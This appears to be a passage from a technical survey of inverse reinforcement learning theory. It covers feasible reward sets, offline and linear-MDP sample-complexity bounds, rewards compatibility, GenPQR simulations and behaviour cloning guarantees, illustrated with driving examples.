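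IRLO's estimated sets approach the right ones as the data grow, but with finite data they can wrongly include or exclude rewards. For example, the estimated subset might include a reward that is not feasible. PIRLO, the pessimistic version of the algorithm, prevents this with high probability. It puts a margin around each estimated transition distribution, wider where there are fewer samples, so that the margins very probably contain the true distributions.

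PIRLO then tests each candidate reward against every law within the margins. It keeps a reward in the subset only if the expert's action is still best when it gets its lowest possible value and every alternative gets its highest. It removes a reward from the superset only if some alternative is better than the expert's action even when the expert's action gets its highest value and the alternative gets its lowest. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the subset smaller and the superset larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set lies between the two, a guarantee that Lazzati and colleagues call inclusion monotonicity. They also prove an accuracy bound, because an empty subset and a superset of all rewards would satisfy inclusion monotonicity trivially.

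In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism usually means giving a low value to actions that the data hardly cover. PIRLO instead applies it to claims about which rewards are feasible. In the middle row of the table, suppose the behavioural data include a few braking trips, all of which ended at the line. If q is the probability that braking leads past the junction, braking earns 1 + 2q in total, so the driver's total of 2 is the best available when q is at most 0.5. While the margin allows q to be as high as 0.6, PIRLO leaves the reward undecided. Once more trips lower that limit to 0.4, PIRLO certifies the reward as feasible.

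This guarantee adds a second term to the bound on the amount of behavioural data. The term grows with H⁶ and 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest probability with which the behavioural policy visits any state-action pair that the expert uses. In a ten-step problem with perfectly even coverage, it is about 100 times as large as the original term. Some of this increase may come from the method of proof, since the paper has no matching lower bound to show that the extra data are necessary.

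PIRLO can also classify a reward from another source as feasible, not feasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues demonstrated this with highway driving data and interpretable rewards.

### Why expert data alone are not enough

The sub-feasible set contains only rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition law that agrees with the data. When the data come only from a deterministic expert, one such law gives an unused action the same next-state probabilities as the expert's action. Under that law the two actions differ only in immediate reward, so the expert's action is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high. This proves the negative result mentioned earlier, that data from a deterministic expert alone can never certify a reward that scores an unused action above the expert's own.

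The super-feasible set contains the true reward from the amber light example and every other reward that would make sense under some possible road layout.

### An earlier analysis with a different target

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about offline data. They kept the older definition, under which the expert must be optimal in every state, and wrote each feasible reward with a formula:

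r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − g(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and g is a penalty that applies only to actions the expert never takes. The first two terms are the shaping terms from the previous section, here without a discount. For a given V and g, the only unknowns are the transition law and which actions the expert uses. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the formula itself, which they call the reward mapping, and compare the true and estimated rewards for each choice of V and g.

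Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), inserts estimates from the data into the formula. It then subtracts a further penalty, which is large for state-action pairs with few observations. With high probability, this ensures that the estimated reward does not exceed the true reward for any state-action pair.

Underestimating the reward is safer than overestimating it when the estimate will be used to train a policy. The trained policy earns at least as much under the true reward as it does under an underestimate. If the underestimate also nearly matches the true value of one good policy, the trained policy must do almost as well as that one. An overestimate doesn't guarantee this, because training could lead the policy towards a reward that does not exist.

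Zhao and colleagues accordingly measure error by the difference between the values that the true and estimated rewards give to a chosen evaluation policy. The amount of data depends on a coverage coefficient C*, which is large when the evaluation policy often visits pairs that the behavioural policy rarely does. For small ε, the required number of episodes is of the order of

H⁴SC* log N / ε²

The factor log N reflects how many functions V the analyst allows. It is at most about S, which again gives a quadratic dependence on the number of states. A lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable when there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far more states than actions, and for those the upper and lower bounds still differ. If the functions V come from a low-dimensional family, log N can be much smaller. Features would therefore reduce one factor of S but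 not the other.

Apart from log N, the rate resembles the known rates for offline reinforcement learning with a given reward, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder.

RLP also has a guarantee when the data contain only the expert's behavior. With the expert as the evaluation policy, C* is 1 and the rate improves to H³S log N / ε². This is consistent with the negative result because the estimated reward only has to value the expert's own policy correctly, which is a weaker goal. RLP subtracts its maximum penalty for any action missing from the data, so the estimated reward discourages these actions regardless of how good or bad the expert considers them.

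Lazzati and colleagues object that, with partial coverage, RLP only provides rewards that make the expert approximately optimal, and only if the behavioural policy is close enough to the expert's. They note that exact optimality is possible with any coverage, but their example is a reward that only restates what the expert did, so exact optimality alone is not much of an advantage. RLP's guarantee is more useful to an engineer who wants to imitate the expert safely, and PIRLO's to an analyst who wants to know which explanations the data rule out.

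### Linear features do not remove the dependence on states

Theorists of ordinary reinforcement learning often avoid the dependence on S by assuming a linear MDP. In this model, the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(s, a) of d known features, and the same features also determine the dynamics:

P(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′) · φ(s, a)

The weights θ and μ(s′) are unknown and can differ between time steps. Two state-action pairs with the same features have the same reward and the same distribution over next states, so data about one also apply to the other. Every policy's Q-function is also linear in the features. The amount of data an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs can then depend on d instead of S.

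Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this advantage disappears when the goal is to learn the feasible set. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the analyst can ask for the expert's action in any state.

The proof uses a problem with one step, two actions and one feature, which can be restated as driving. A driver arrives at one of S equally likely junctions. The feature is 1 for braking and 0 for driving on, so braking has reward θ and driving on has reward 0. If the driver brakes at every junction, any θ of zero or more is feasible. If the driver brakes at every junction but one, θ must also be zero or less, so only θ = 0 is feasible. With a million junctions, an analyst who has seen the driver brake at 999,999 of them still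 doesn't know which of these sets is right.

The features can't reduce the amount of data needed because a linear MDP restricts the rewards and the dynamics but not the expert's policy. If the analyst knows that policy, including which states it reaches, only the dynamics have to be estimated. Lazzati and colleagues prove that about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes are enough for this, regardless of the number of states. But an analyst will rarely know the complete policy of a human demonstrator.

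Another possible remedy is to assume that nearby states are similar. Lazzati and colleagues show that this helps if the features of the expert's chosen action change slowly from one state to the next. The analyst can then divide the state space into small regions and observe the expert once in each, but if two actions have almost the same features, the regions must be tiny and there may be far too many of them. It is not enough for each action's features to change slowly, because the driver could still choose different actions at two neighbouring junctions.

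Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) observe in *Reward Compatibility* that the same worst case applies to several of the broader function classes used in reinforcement learning theory, because those classes contain all linear MDPs. They also extend the result to experts who fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range.

### Features that allow only the zero reward

Linear rewards can fail even when the data are perfect. At each step, one set of weights has to make the expert's action best in every state the expert reaches. In their 2024 paper on linear MDPs, Lazzati and colleagues compare the features of the actions the expert chose with those of the actions it rejected. If no hyperplane separates the two groups at any step, the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

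A driving version of their example has a single step and two states, an amber light and a green light. The only feature is again 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. The driver brakes at amber and drives on at green.

| Light | Feature of the chosen action | Feature of the rejected action | Condition on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 1 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | θ ≤ 0 |

The chosen actions have feature values 0 and 1, and so do the rejected ones, so no weight can separate them and only θ = 0 meets both conditions. The driver's behaviour is sensible, but the features don't capture the reason for it. Separate features for braking at amber and braking at green would explain the behaviour, with a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second.

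A mistake by the driver can also leave only the zero reward, since one junction out of a million was enough to do so in the earlier example. An analyst can't tell from that result alone whether a feature is missing or the driver made a mistake.

### Rewards compatibility

The feasible set is so fragile because a reward is either in it or not. Lazzati and colleagues propose a graded measure instead, which they call rewards compatibility. It is the expert's shortfall under a candidate reward r, the same quantity that Kim and colleagues used to evaluate a learned reward:

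C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

J*(r) is the highest expected total reward achievable under r, and J_E(r) is the expert's expected total. The smaller the shortfall J*(r) − J_E(r), the more compatible r is with the expert's behavior. The feasible set consists of the rewards with zero shortfall.

In the paper's illustration, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and chooses the muffin. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 is almost right, since the expert's choice falls 0.01 short of the best option under it. Under a candidate that gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1, the shortfall is 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates without distinguishing the small error from the large one.

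But a third candidate, which assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup, also has a shortfall of 0.01. It is badly wrong about the cake and the soup, and an expert who always eats the muffin provides no evidence about either. Rewards compatibility therefore keeps all the ambiguity of the feasible set, as Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge.

Using the average shortfall removes the need to check every state. If the driver brakes at all but one of S junctions and the candidate reward has θ = 1, the driver loses 1 at a single junction, so the shortfall is 1/S, or one millionth for a million junctions. Overlooking that junction now changes the answer by a millionth, whereas before it changed the feasible set from a range of rewards to a single point. The analyst only needs to estimate an average over trips, which a moderate sample can do well.

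The task also changes from listing rewards to judging them one at a time. The analyst supplies a reward and a threshold, and the algorithm accepts the reward if its estimated shortfall is at most the threshold. If every estimate is within ε of the true shortfall and the threshold is ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward, and every reward it accepts has a true shortfall of at most 2ε.

### CATY-IRL and its cost

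CATY-IRL (short for Compatibility for IRL) first explores the environment using reward-free exploration, which collects enough transitions to plan well for any reward specified later. Given a candidate reward, it then estimates the two parts of the shortfall separately. It estimates J_E by averaging the candidate's total reward over the expert's recorded trajectories, and J* by planning with the exploration data to find the best achievable total. It subtracts the estimate of J_E from the estimate of J* and compares the result with the threshold.

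In a linear MDP, the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of states, S. Estimating J_E requires only the average features along the expert's trajectories, and about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² trajectories are enough. Exploration takes about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes.

For tables, the number of exploration episodes is of the order of

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

For a small problem with H = 10, S = 100, A = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5 billion episodes, before any constants. This is the product of H³SA/ε², which is 1,000 × 500 / 0.01, or 50 million, and S + log(1/δ), which is 100 + log 20, or about 103. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so totals lie between −10 and 10, and ε is 0.5% of that range. Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

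Much of this data is needed to ensure accuracy for every possible reward at once. If the analyst names only a few candidate rewards in advance, the S inside the bracket disappears and the figure drops to about 150 million. The next table shows how the full requirement changes with the number of states, with the other values unchanged and ten features in the linear case.

| States | Exploration episodes with a table | Exploration episodes with 10 linear features |
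|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 50 trillion | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 trillion | 1.3 billion |

With only 100 states, features save relatively little data, and with about 20 features they would save almost none. They become essential as the number of states grows. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case, but the paper includes no experiments to measure the difference. Lazzati and colleagues also concede that the assumptions of a linear MDP are too strong for many real applications.

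CATY-IRL uses a fixed dataset of expert trajectories, but it also needs exploration episodes in which the learner chooses its own actions, so its rate is not an offline guarantee. A car manufacturer could run these episodes in a simulator. A hospital that has only last year's treatment records cannot run them, so the bound does not apply to it.

### Compatibility from a fixed dataset

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues add an offline version called CATY-OFF-IRL. Partial coverage is again a problem because the best policy under a candidate reward might depend on actions absent from the data, which would leave J* undetermined. They therefore define robust forms of compatibility that account for the missing transitions, much as the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets do.

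For tables, the required number of behavioural trajectories is of the order of

H⁴ log(1/δ) (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²d_min)

where d_min is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy visits any pair it covers at a given step. In the same small problem, perfectly even coverage of all 500 pairs makes d_min equal to 1/500, and the bound is about 150 billion trajectories. Logs of real behaviour are never so even. If the rarest pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the figure rises to about 31 trillion. These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce them. The rate is the same for an expert whose shortfall lies within a known range.

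Lazzati and colleagues left offline linear MDPs for future work because they define coverage separately for each state-action pair, and that definition does not carry over to features. With features, a dataset can lack most pairs and still be informative if the recorded pairs vary in enough directions in feature space. Offline reinforcement learning already has definitions of coverage for linear MDPs, and an offline guarantee for compatibility in that setting would need to build on them.

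## Guarantees and simulations for general function classes

The proofs about optimal experts concern a set of rewards, but under the maximum-entropy model a normalisation leaves only one to estimate. An analyst can find it using standard classification, which predicts the demonstrator's action, and regression, which predicts a number. Both work with neural networks, decision trees and many other function classes, so the analyst does not have to assume a linear MDP.

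### From a policy to a reward

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in that order. The method requires an anchor action. It first estimates the policy, for which the paper used adversarial IRL. It then estimates the anchor action's Q-value by repeated regression on the transitions in which the demonstrator took that action. The log ratios of the actions' probabilities then give the other Q-values. A final regression estimates the discounted value of the next state, which is subtracted from Q to get the reward.

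The Q-function stage wastes data by ignoring every transition in which the demonstrator did not take the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, presents a successor called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward) that uses all the transitions. It normalises the reward so that, in each state s, the average reward under a reference policy μ equals a chosen value g(s). Using an anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks the same action.

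GenPQR treats the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as if it were a reward, and works out how much of it the reference policy would collect:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′ | s′)Q(s′, a′)]

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s)Q(s, a′) + g(s)

The sums run over actions a′, and the expectation is over the next state s′. To see why this works, let V(s) be minus the μ-average of Q in state s. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r = log π + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is the form of every reward that fits the policy. Averaging the second equation over μ gives g(s), so the normalisation also holds.

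We can check this on the earlier two-state problem, in which the demonstrator took action a and returned to A 80% of the time. With b as the anchor, its reward set to 0, and γ = 0.5, Q is log 0.2 = −1.61 for b and log 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1.61) = −1.03 for a. Subtracting b's Q-value from both gives rewards of 0.58 for a and 0 for b, the same as before.

With recorded data, the analyst follows five steps:

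1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, raise very small predicted probabilities to a minimum, and take logarithms.
2. Set Q to zero everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition, compute a target: the log-probability of the recorded action, minus g, plus γ times the μ-average of the current Q in the next state.
4. Fit a new Q by regressing these targets on the recorded states and actions, then repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
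5. In each state, subtract the μ-average of Q and add g.

Steps 2 to 4 are fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to evaluate a policy from offline data, except that log π replaces the observed reward. The analyst never has to model the transition law, because each recorded next state is a sample from it.

Reweighting whole trajectories by how much more likely they are under μ than under the demonstrator's policy would be a more direct way to evaluate μ, but it fails over long horizons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that the weights multiply from step to step, so the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the demonstrator takes the anchor action 16% of the time, a run of ten anchor actions has a weight of 6.25¹⁰, or about 91 million. Regression avoids this because trajectories that pass through similar states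 contribute to the same estimate.

### What the error bound depends on

For n recorded transitions, the root-mean-square error of GenPQR's reward over the recorded state-action pairs is at most of the order of

√(C_μ C) / (1 − γ) × [ε + √(d_Q / n) + √(d_π / n) / √p]

with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The two terms that contain n are sampling errors, one from the regressions and one from the classifier. The quantities d_Q and d_π measure how flexible the two function classes are. Four times as much data halves both terms.

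More data does not reduce ε, the inherent Bellman error. The rule in step 3 gives exact targets for each function in the regression class, and ε is the largest gap between any function's targets and the closest function in the class to those targets. If ε is zero, every target lies in the class, a property called Bellman completeness.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in log π at one step carries over into the values of all earlier steps. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

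C_μ and C describe coverage. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s), and C multiplies it by two ratios that compare the recorded states with those the reference policy would visit. If the demonstrator takes the anchor action 16% of the time in some state, C_μ is at least 6.25. The other factors in C are at least 1, so √(C_μ C) is also at least 6.25. An analyst can reduce C_μ to 1 by using the demonstrator's policy as μ, but must then know the demonstrator's average reward in each state.

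Finally, p is a lower limit on the probabilities that the demonstrator and the classifier give to every action. It matters because GenPQR needs accurate logarithms of these probabilities. Overestimating a probability by 0.001 changes its logarithm by 0.002 if the true value is 0.5, but by 0.69 if the true value is 0.001. The bound is therefore very large for a nearly deterministic demonstrator, even when there are few actions.

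Language tasks also have many actions. With 50,000 possible tokens, at least one has a probability p of 1/50,000 or less, so 1/√p is at least about 224. For two equally likely actions it is about 1.4, and offsetting the increase would take 25,000 times as much data. This calculation concerns an upper bound, not a measured failure, and GenPQR's experiments had at most 40 actions.

Much of this factor may come from the proof, which uses the inequality eˣ − 1 − x ≥ px²/2, where x is the log of the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. The ratio of eˣ − 1 − x to x² is smallest at the lowest possible x, which is log p. For p = 1/50,000, this minimum is about 0.084, but the proof uses p/2 = 0.00001. Using 0.084 instead would reduce the multiplier on the classifier's error at this step from about 316 to about 3.5. Rare tokens would still be a problem for coverage, because an anchor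 token with a probability of 1/50,000 in some context makes C_μ at least 50,000.

DeepPQR's bound is harder to satisfy than GenPQR's. It depends on the largest error in log π at any state-action pair, so one badly estimated rare action can make the guarantee useless. It also applies only to a particular neural-network architecture. GenPQR's bound depends on the classifier's average error and allows any function class.

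### Simulations with a known reward

The GenPQR experiments use an artificial world adapted from Geng and colleagues, with five-dimensional continuous states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and trajectories of ten steps. The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and the anchor action's true reward is zero, so all the error comes from estimation. Such a test can show which method makes better use of the same data, but not whether the model suits human demonstrators.

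In the main comparison, DeepPQR and GenPQR used the same estimated policy, so only the later stages differed. The table shows the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over 100 independent runs of the whole simulation with different random seeds.

| Training trajectories | Anchor transitions | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
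| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor transitions are scarce. It almost disappears in the last row, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap and both methods' estimates have a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward.

Another test fixed the number of trajectories at 2,500 and increased the number of actions from five to 40. The demonstrator then took the anchor action less often, and anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 with either of two policy estimators. However, the researchers clipped all estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. That is reasonable for 40 actions but not for 50,000 tokens, because almost all of their probabilities would be raised to 0.01.

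In a broader comparison with 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, fit to the recorded choices was a poor guide to reward accuracy. Two versions of GenPQR predicted held-out actions equally well because they used the same behaviour-cloned policy, but the reward error was 0.37 for the version that estimated Q with a neural network and 1.07 for the one that used boosted decision trees. Using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

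The last experiment combined two datasets in a world with 20 actions. One had 2,500 trajectories of states and actions without rewards. The other had states and noisy outcomes without actions, from a population that followed the same policy π. The outcomes give that policy's average reward g(s) in each state, so the analyst can use π itself as the reference policy.

With 100 outcome trajectories, the combined estimate was about as accurate as GenPQR with an anchor. With 5,000, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. It was also more accurate than GenPQR with an anchor in all 100 seeds. A version that used the true policy and the true average reward had an error of 0.10, so about half of the combined estimate's error came from estimating those two inputs. The improvement over GenPQR depends on reward information that most behaviour logs lack.

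### When repeated regression diverges

In supervised learning, given sufficient data, it is enough for the function class to contain the right function, a condition called realizability. Jiang and Xie emphasise that realizability is often not enough in reinforcement learning, even for evaluating a single policy.

A small example shows how fitted Q-evaluation can fail. There are two states, X and Y, each with one action that leads to Y. All rewards are zero, so the true value is zero in both states. The function class has one weight, w, and gives X the value w and Y the value 2w, so it contains the true value function at w = 0. Half of the data come from X and half from Y.

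If the current weight is w, both targets are γ · 2w because both states lead to Y. The new weight w′ minimises (w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)², which gives w′ = 1.2γw. With γ = 0.9, each round of regression multiplies the weight by 1.08, so any initial error grows about 2,200-fold in 100 rounds, even with an infinite dataset.

The class is not Bellman complete, because the targets are equal in X and Y but every nonzero function in the class gives Y twice the value of X. Adding a constant term would fix this, since the class could then represent any pair of values. A larger class does not always help, though, because each added function has its own targets, which must also lie in the class.

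### Fitting choices and values together

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, avoid repeated regression by training a single Q-function on one combined loss. For a recorded state s and action a, the loss is

−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a = a₀] · (r(s, a₀) + γE[V_Q(s′)] − Q(s, a₀))²

Here π_Q and V_Q are the policy and value that the maximum-entropy equations assign to Q, a₀ is the anchor action, and 1[a = a₀] is 1 for anchor transitions and 0 otherwise. The first term fits Q to the observed choices, and the second fixes the level of the Q-values in each state by requiring the anchor's Q-value to satisfy the Bellman equation. Kang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the average loss gives the true Q-function in every state the demonstrator reaches.

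The squared term is hard to estimate because the data contain only one next state for each transition. As Kang explains in his lecture notes, replacing the expected value E[V_Q(s′)] with the observed V_Q(s′) gives the right target on average, but squaring the error adds a bias. This bias is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. If an anchor action leads with equal probability to states worth 3 and 1, that variance is 1, and with γ = 0.9 even the correct Q-function has an average squared error of 0.81. Training would reduce this false error by making the values of the next states more alike.

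Kang and colleagues remove the bias by training a second function to estimate the expected value of the next state, alternating its updates with those of Q. The correction is exact only if the second function can represent this expectation for every Q tried during training, a requirement similar to Bellman completeness.

They also prove that the training converges to the true Q-function, using the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient of a loss can be zero only at a global minimum. The statistical error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The optimisation error falls with the fourth root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The reward does not have to be linear in features, whereas the comparable guarantee for Zeng and colleagues' method covers only linear rewards. The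 method still assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator and a known anchor reward.

Kang and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed existing approaches both on a simulation of Rust's bus-engine problem and on a version with a very large state space. The method does not need an estimate of the transition law, which is an advantage in the larger problem, where several standard algorithms become impractical. The GenPQR simulations did not include Kang and colleagues' method, so they don't show whether it or GenPQR recovers rewards more accurately.

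### Problems that defeat every algorithm

The divergence in the two-state example is a fault of one algorithm, but *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) constructs policy-evaluation problems that are hard for any algorithm. In these problems, the Q-function is linear in d known features, and the recorded data vary equally in every direction of feature space, which is the best coverage possible by that measure.

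The states in their construction are arranged in levels. The only informative rewards in the data are at the lowest level, where they are +1 or −1 with a very small average. Rewards in states missing from the data make the value grow from each level to the next, and the task is to estimate the value of a top-level state that is also missing. With γ = 0.9 and 100 features arranged in 50 levels, distinguishing a top value of 1 from a top value of 0 requires detecting an average reward of about five in ten million, which takes trillions of observations. In a variant whose data omit the informative rewards, even an infinite dataset is not enough.

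This is why GenPQR's bound requires the recorded states to cover those the reference policy would visit, even if the recorded features are varied.

Training a policy on the learned reward adds another difficulty, because the learner must choose between policies as well as evaluate them. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that the learner can still need a very large dataset even when the function class contains the optimal Q-function and is Bellman complete, and the data cover the optimal policy.

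Their construction can be described as a driving problem. Two roads leave the starting point, and one has a higher average reward by a small amount Δ. The better road leads through one of many side streets to a junction where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other road leads through different side streets to a junction where only one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1. Every side street has the same optimal value, so one can't tell from the functions in the class which junction it leads to.

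A learner that takes the wrong road has to guess at the junction. To find the right road, it can either try to detect Δ in the noisy payments, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same side street appears in two records, one showing how a driver reached it and the other showing where it leads, which takes about √S samples for S states. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, either approach needs about a million samples, even though the class contains only four functions.

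Liu and colleagues also show that learning becomes feasible if the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy and Bellman completeness also holds. The amount of data required then grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the allowed shortfall in performance. This result is relevant to the maximum-entropy model because an entropy bonus is such a penalty, with uniformly random actions as the reference. These results assume that the data include the true rewards, so an analyst who uses a learned reward must add the error in that reward to the error in these results.

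### Learning a good policy without a reward

Behaviour cloning does not need most of these conditions. Kang and colleagues point out that any Q-function that minimises their combined loss also minimises the behaviour-cloning loss, but not the other way round. They conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward, and recommend behaviour cloning to anyone who only wants to imitate.

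Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that when a policy is cloned using the logarithmic loss, its shortfall from the expert has a bound that does not include the number of steps. If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, and a class of N policies contains the policy of a deterministic expert, then with n recorded trajectories the clone's expected shortfall is of the order of R log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The traditional estimate is more pessimistic because it assumes that mistakes compound. If the clone errs with probability e at each of H steps, and one error can ruin every later step, the total loss can be of the order of eH².

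The probability that the clone makes all the expert's choices on a trip is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each choice. The logarithm of this product is minus the trip's total logarithmic loss. If that total averages L, the clone reproduces a whole expert trip with probability at least exp(−L). Its expected shortfall is then at most R(1 − exp(−L)), which is less than RL. With an average loss of 0.05 per trip, the expected shortfall is less than 5% of R, whether the trip has ten steps or 10,000.

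The horizon can still matter indirectly. If every step has its own reward, R grows with the number of steps, and a policy with separate parameters for each step makes N larger. Imitating a stochastic expert generally takes more data, because the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. But the function class only has to contain the expert's policy, and behaviour cloning needs neither Bellman completeness nor data about actions the expert avoids.

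The expert's policy may itself be too complicated for the chosen class. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, replace the assumption about the expert with one about the environment: under the true reward, the Q-functions of policies belong to a known class. Their approach uses a standard identity for the gap between the expert and any other policy π:

J(expert) − J(π) = E[Q^π(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s)Q^π(s, a′)] / (1 − γ)

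J is the expected discounted reward, Q^π is the Q-function of π, and the expectation is over the expert's own state-action pairs. The learner doesn't know Q^π, because it doesn't know the reward. But if a policy makes the right-hand side small for every function in the class, its gap to the expert must be small too. Moulin and colleagues' algorithm, SPOIL, searches for such a policy by minimizing the right-hand side for whichever function in the class makes it largest. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² for linear classes and 1/ε⁴ for general classes, where ε is the allowed gap.

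Chen and colleagues' hard problems also have linear Q-functions. Imitation avoids this difficulty because the identity compares the two policies only in states the expert visits, so the learner does not need to estimate values in other states. The intermediate functions SPOIL finds are not estimates of the expert's preferences.

An analyst therefore does not need a reward to perform about as well as the demonstrator in the same environment. To predict behaviour under changed incentives, the analyst does not need a normalised reward if the transition law stays the same. For example, to predict how a shop's customers would respond to a coupon, Kang and colleagues suggest adding the coupon's value to the learned reward and running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the recorded transitions. Rewards that differ only by shaping still lead to the same predicted behaviour after this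 addition, so log π would work as well as GenPQR's normalised estimate. If the intervention changes the transition law, the analyst needs a model of the new law, and the choice of normalisation matters.

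## One method tested in a grid and in a language model

Most of the methods so far assume either an optimal expert or a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model. A group of drivers with different weaknesses may fit neither description. Kim and colleagues designed their 2026 method for such a group. They proved results for the tabular version, then replaced the table with neural networks and tried the method on a language model.

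### Optimal behaviour as a linear program

The method relies on the fact that linear inequalities can show whether a policy is optimal. Take any function v of the state that satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]

for every state-action pair. No policy can earn more than v(s) from state s, because v(s) already covers each action's reward and everything that follows. Multiplying the average of v over the starting states by 1 − γ therefore gives an upper bound on every policy's return, which here means the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a). By linear-programming duality, the lowest such bound equals the best possible return. A demonstrator is therefore optimal exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities and gives a bound equal to the demonstrator's own return.

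These conditions are linear in both r and v, so a standard solver can search for them together. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to recordings of a single expert. It replaces the unknown transition law and occupancy measure with counts from the data, and loosens the conditions slightly to allow for sampling error. The rewards that satisfy these looser conditions form a convex set with flat sides, so one can easily add further linear constraints, such as human judgements about which of two trajectories is better.

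Their main theorem compares the expert with policies that visit each pair at most B times as often as the expert does. With N trajectories of H steps, and with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no such policy beats the expert under a reward in the estimated set by more than about

ε_g + (1 + B)γᴴ + √(2 log(1/δ) / N) + B√(2SA log(2/δ) / N)

where ε_g is slack that the analyst chooses. For 10 states, two actions, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, the last term falls to 0.1 after about 1.5 million trajectories.

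The second term depends on the length of the recordings, and more trajectories do not reduce it. In the paper's simulation, which has 10 states and two actions, γ is 0.95 and H is 20. With B = 10 the term is 3.9, although two returns cannot differ by more than 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Recordings of about 92 steps would bring the term below 0.1. The linear program still generally found better rewards in this simulation than the likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, so the results are much better than the bound guarantees.

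The theorem also needs to be restricted to policies that stay on state-action pairs the expert visits. The method gives every unrecorded pair a reward of 0, but recorded pairs can have negative rewards. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the expert always takes the first. With enough data, a reward of −1 for the first action satisfies the constraints, but the second action is then the better choice because it automatically gets 0. This example contradicts the paper's claim that a large enough B covers every policy.

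### Turning a declared shortfall into a constraint

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) showed that weaker demonstrators can help narrow down the reward. If an optimal expert takes one action, a weaker demonstrator takes another, and the analyst knows that the weaker one's expected return is at most ξ lower, then the two actions' rewards can't be too far apart. A weaker demonstrator adds nothing if it copies the expert exactly or if ξ is very large. The analysis also requires recordings of the optimal expert.

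Kim and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement. Someone declares a maximum shortfall ε_k for each demonstrator k, and the condition for optimality becomes

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − R_k ≤ ε_k

where s₀ is the starting state and R_k is the demonstrator's return under the candidate reward. All the demonstrators share one v, since the best possible return doesn't depend on who is driving. In the theory, rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs. Without some fixed scale, an analyst could satisfy any ε_k by shrinking the reward.

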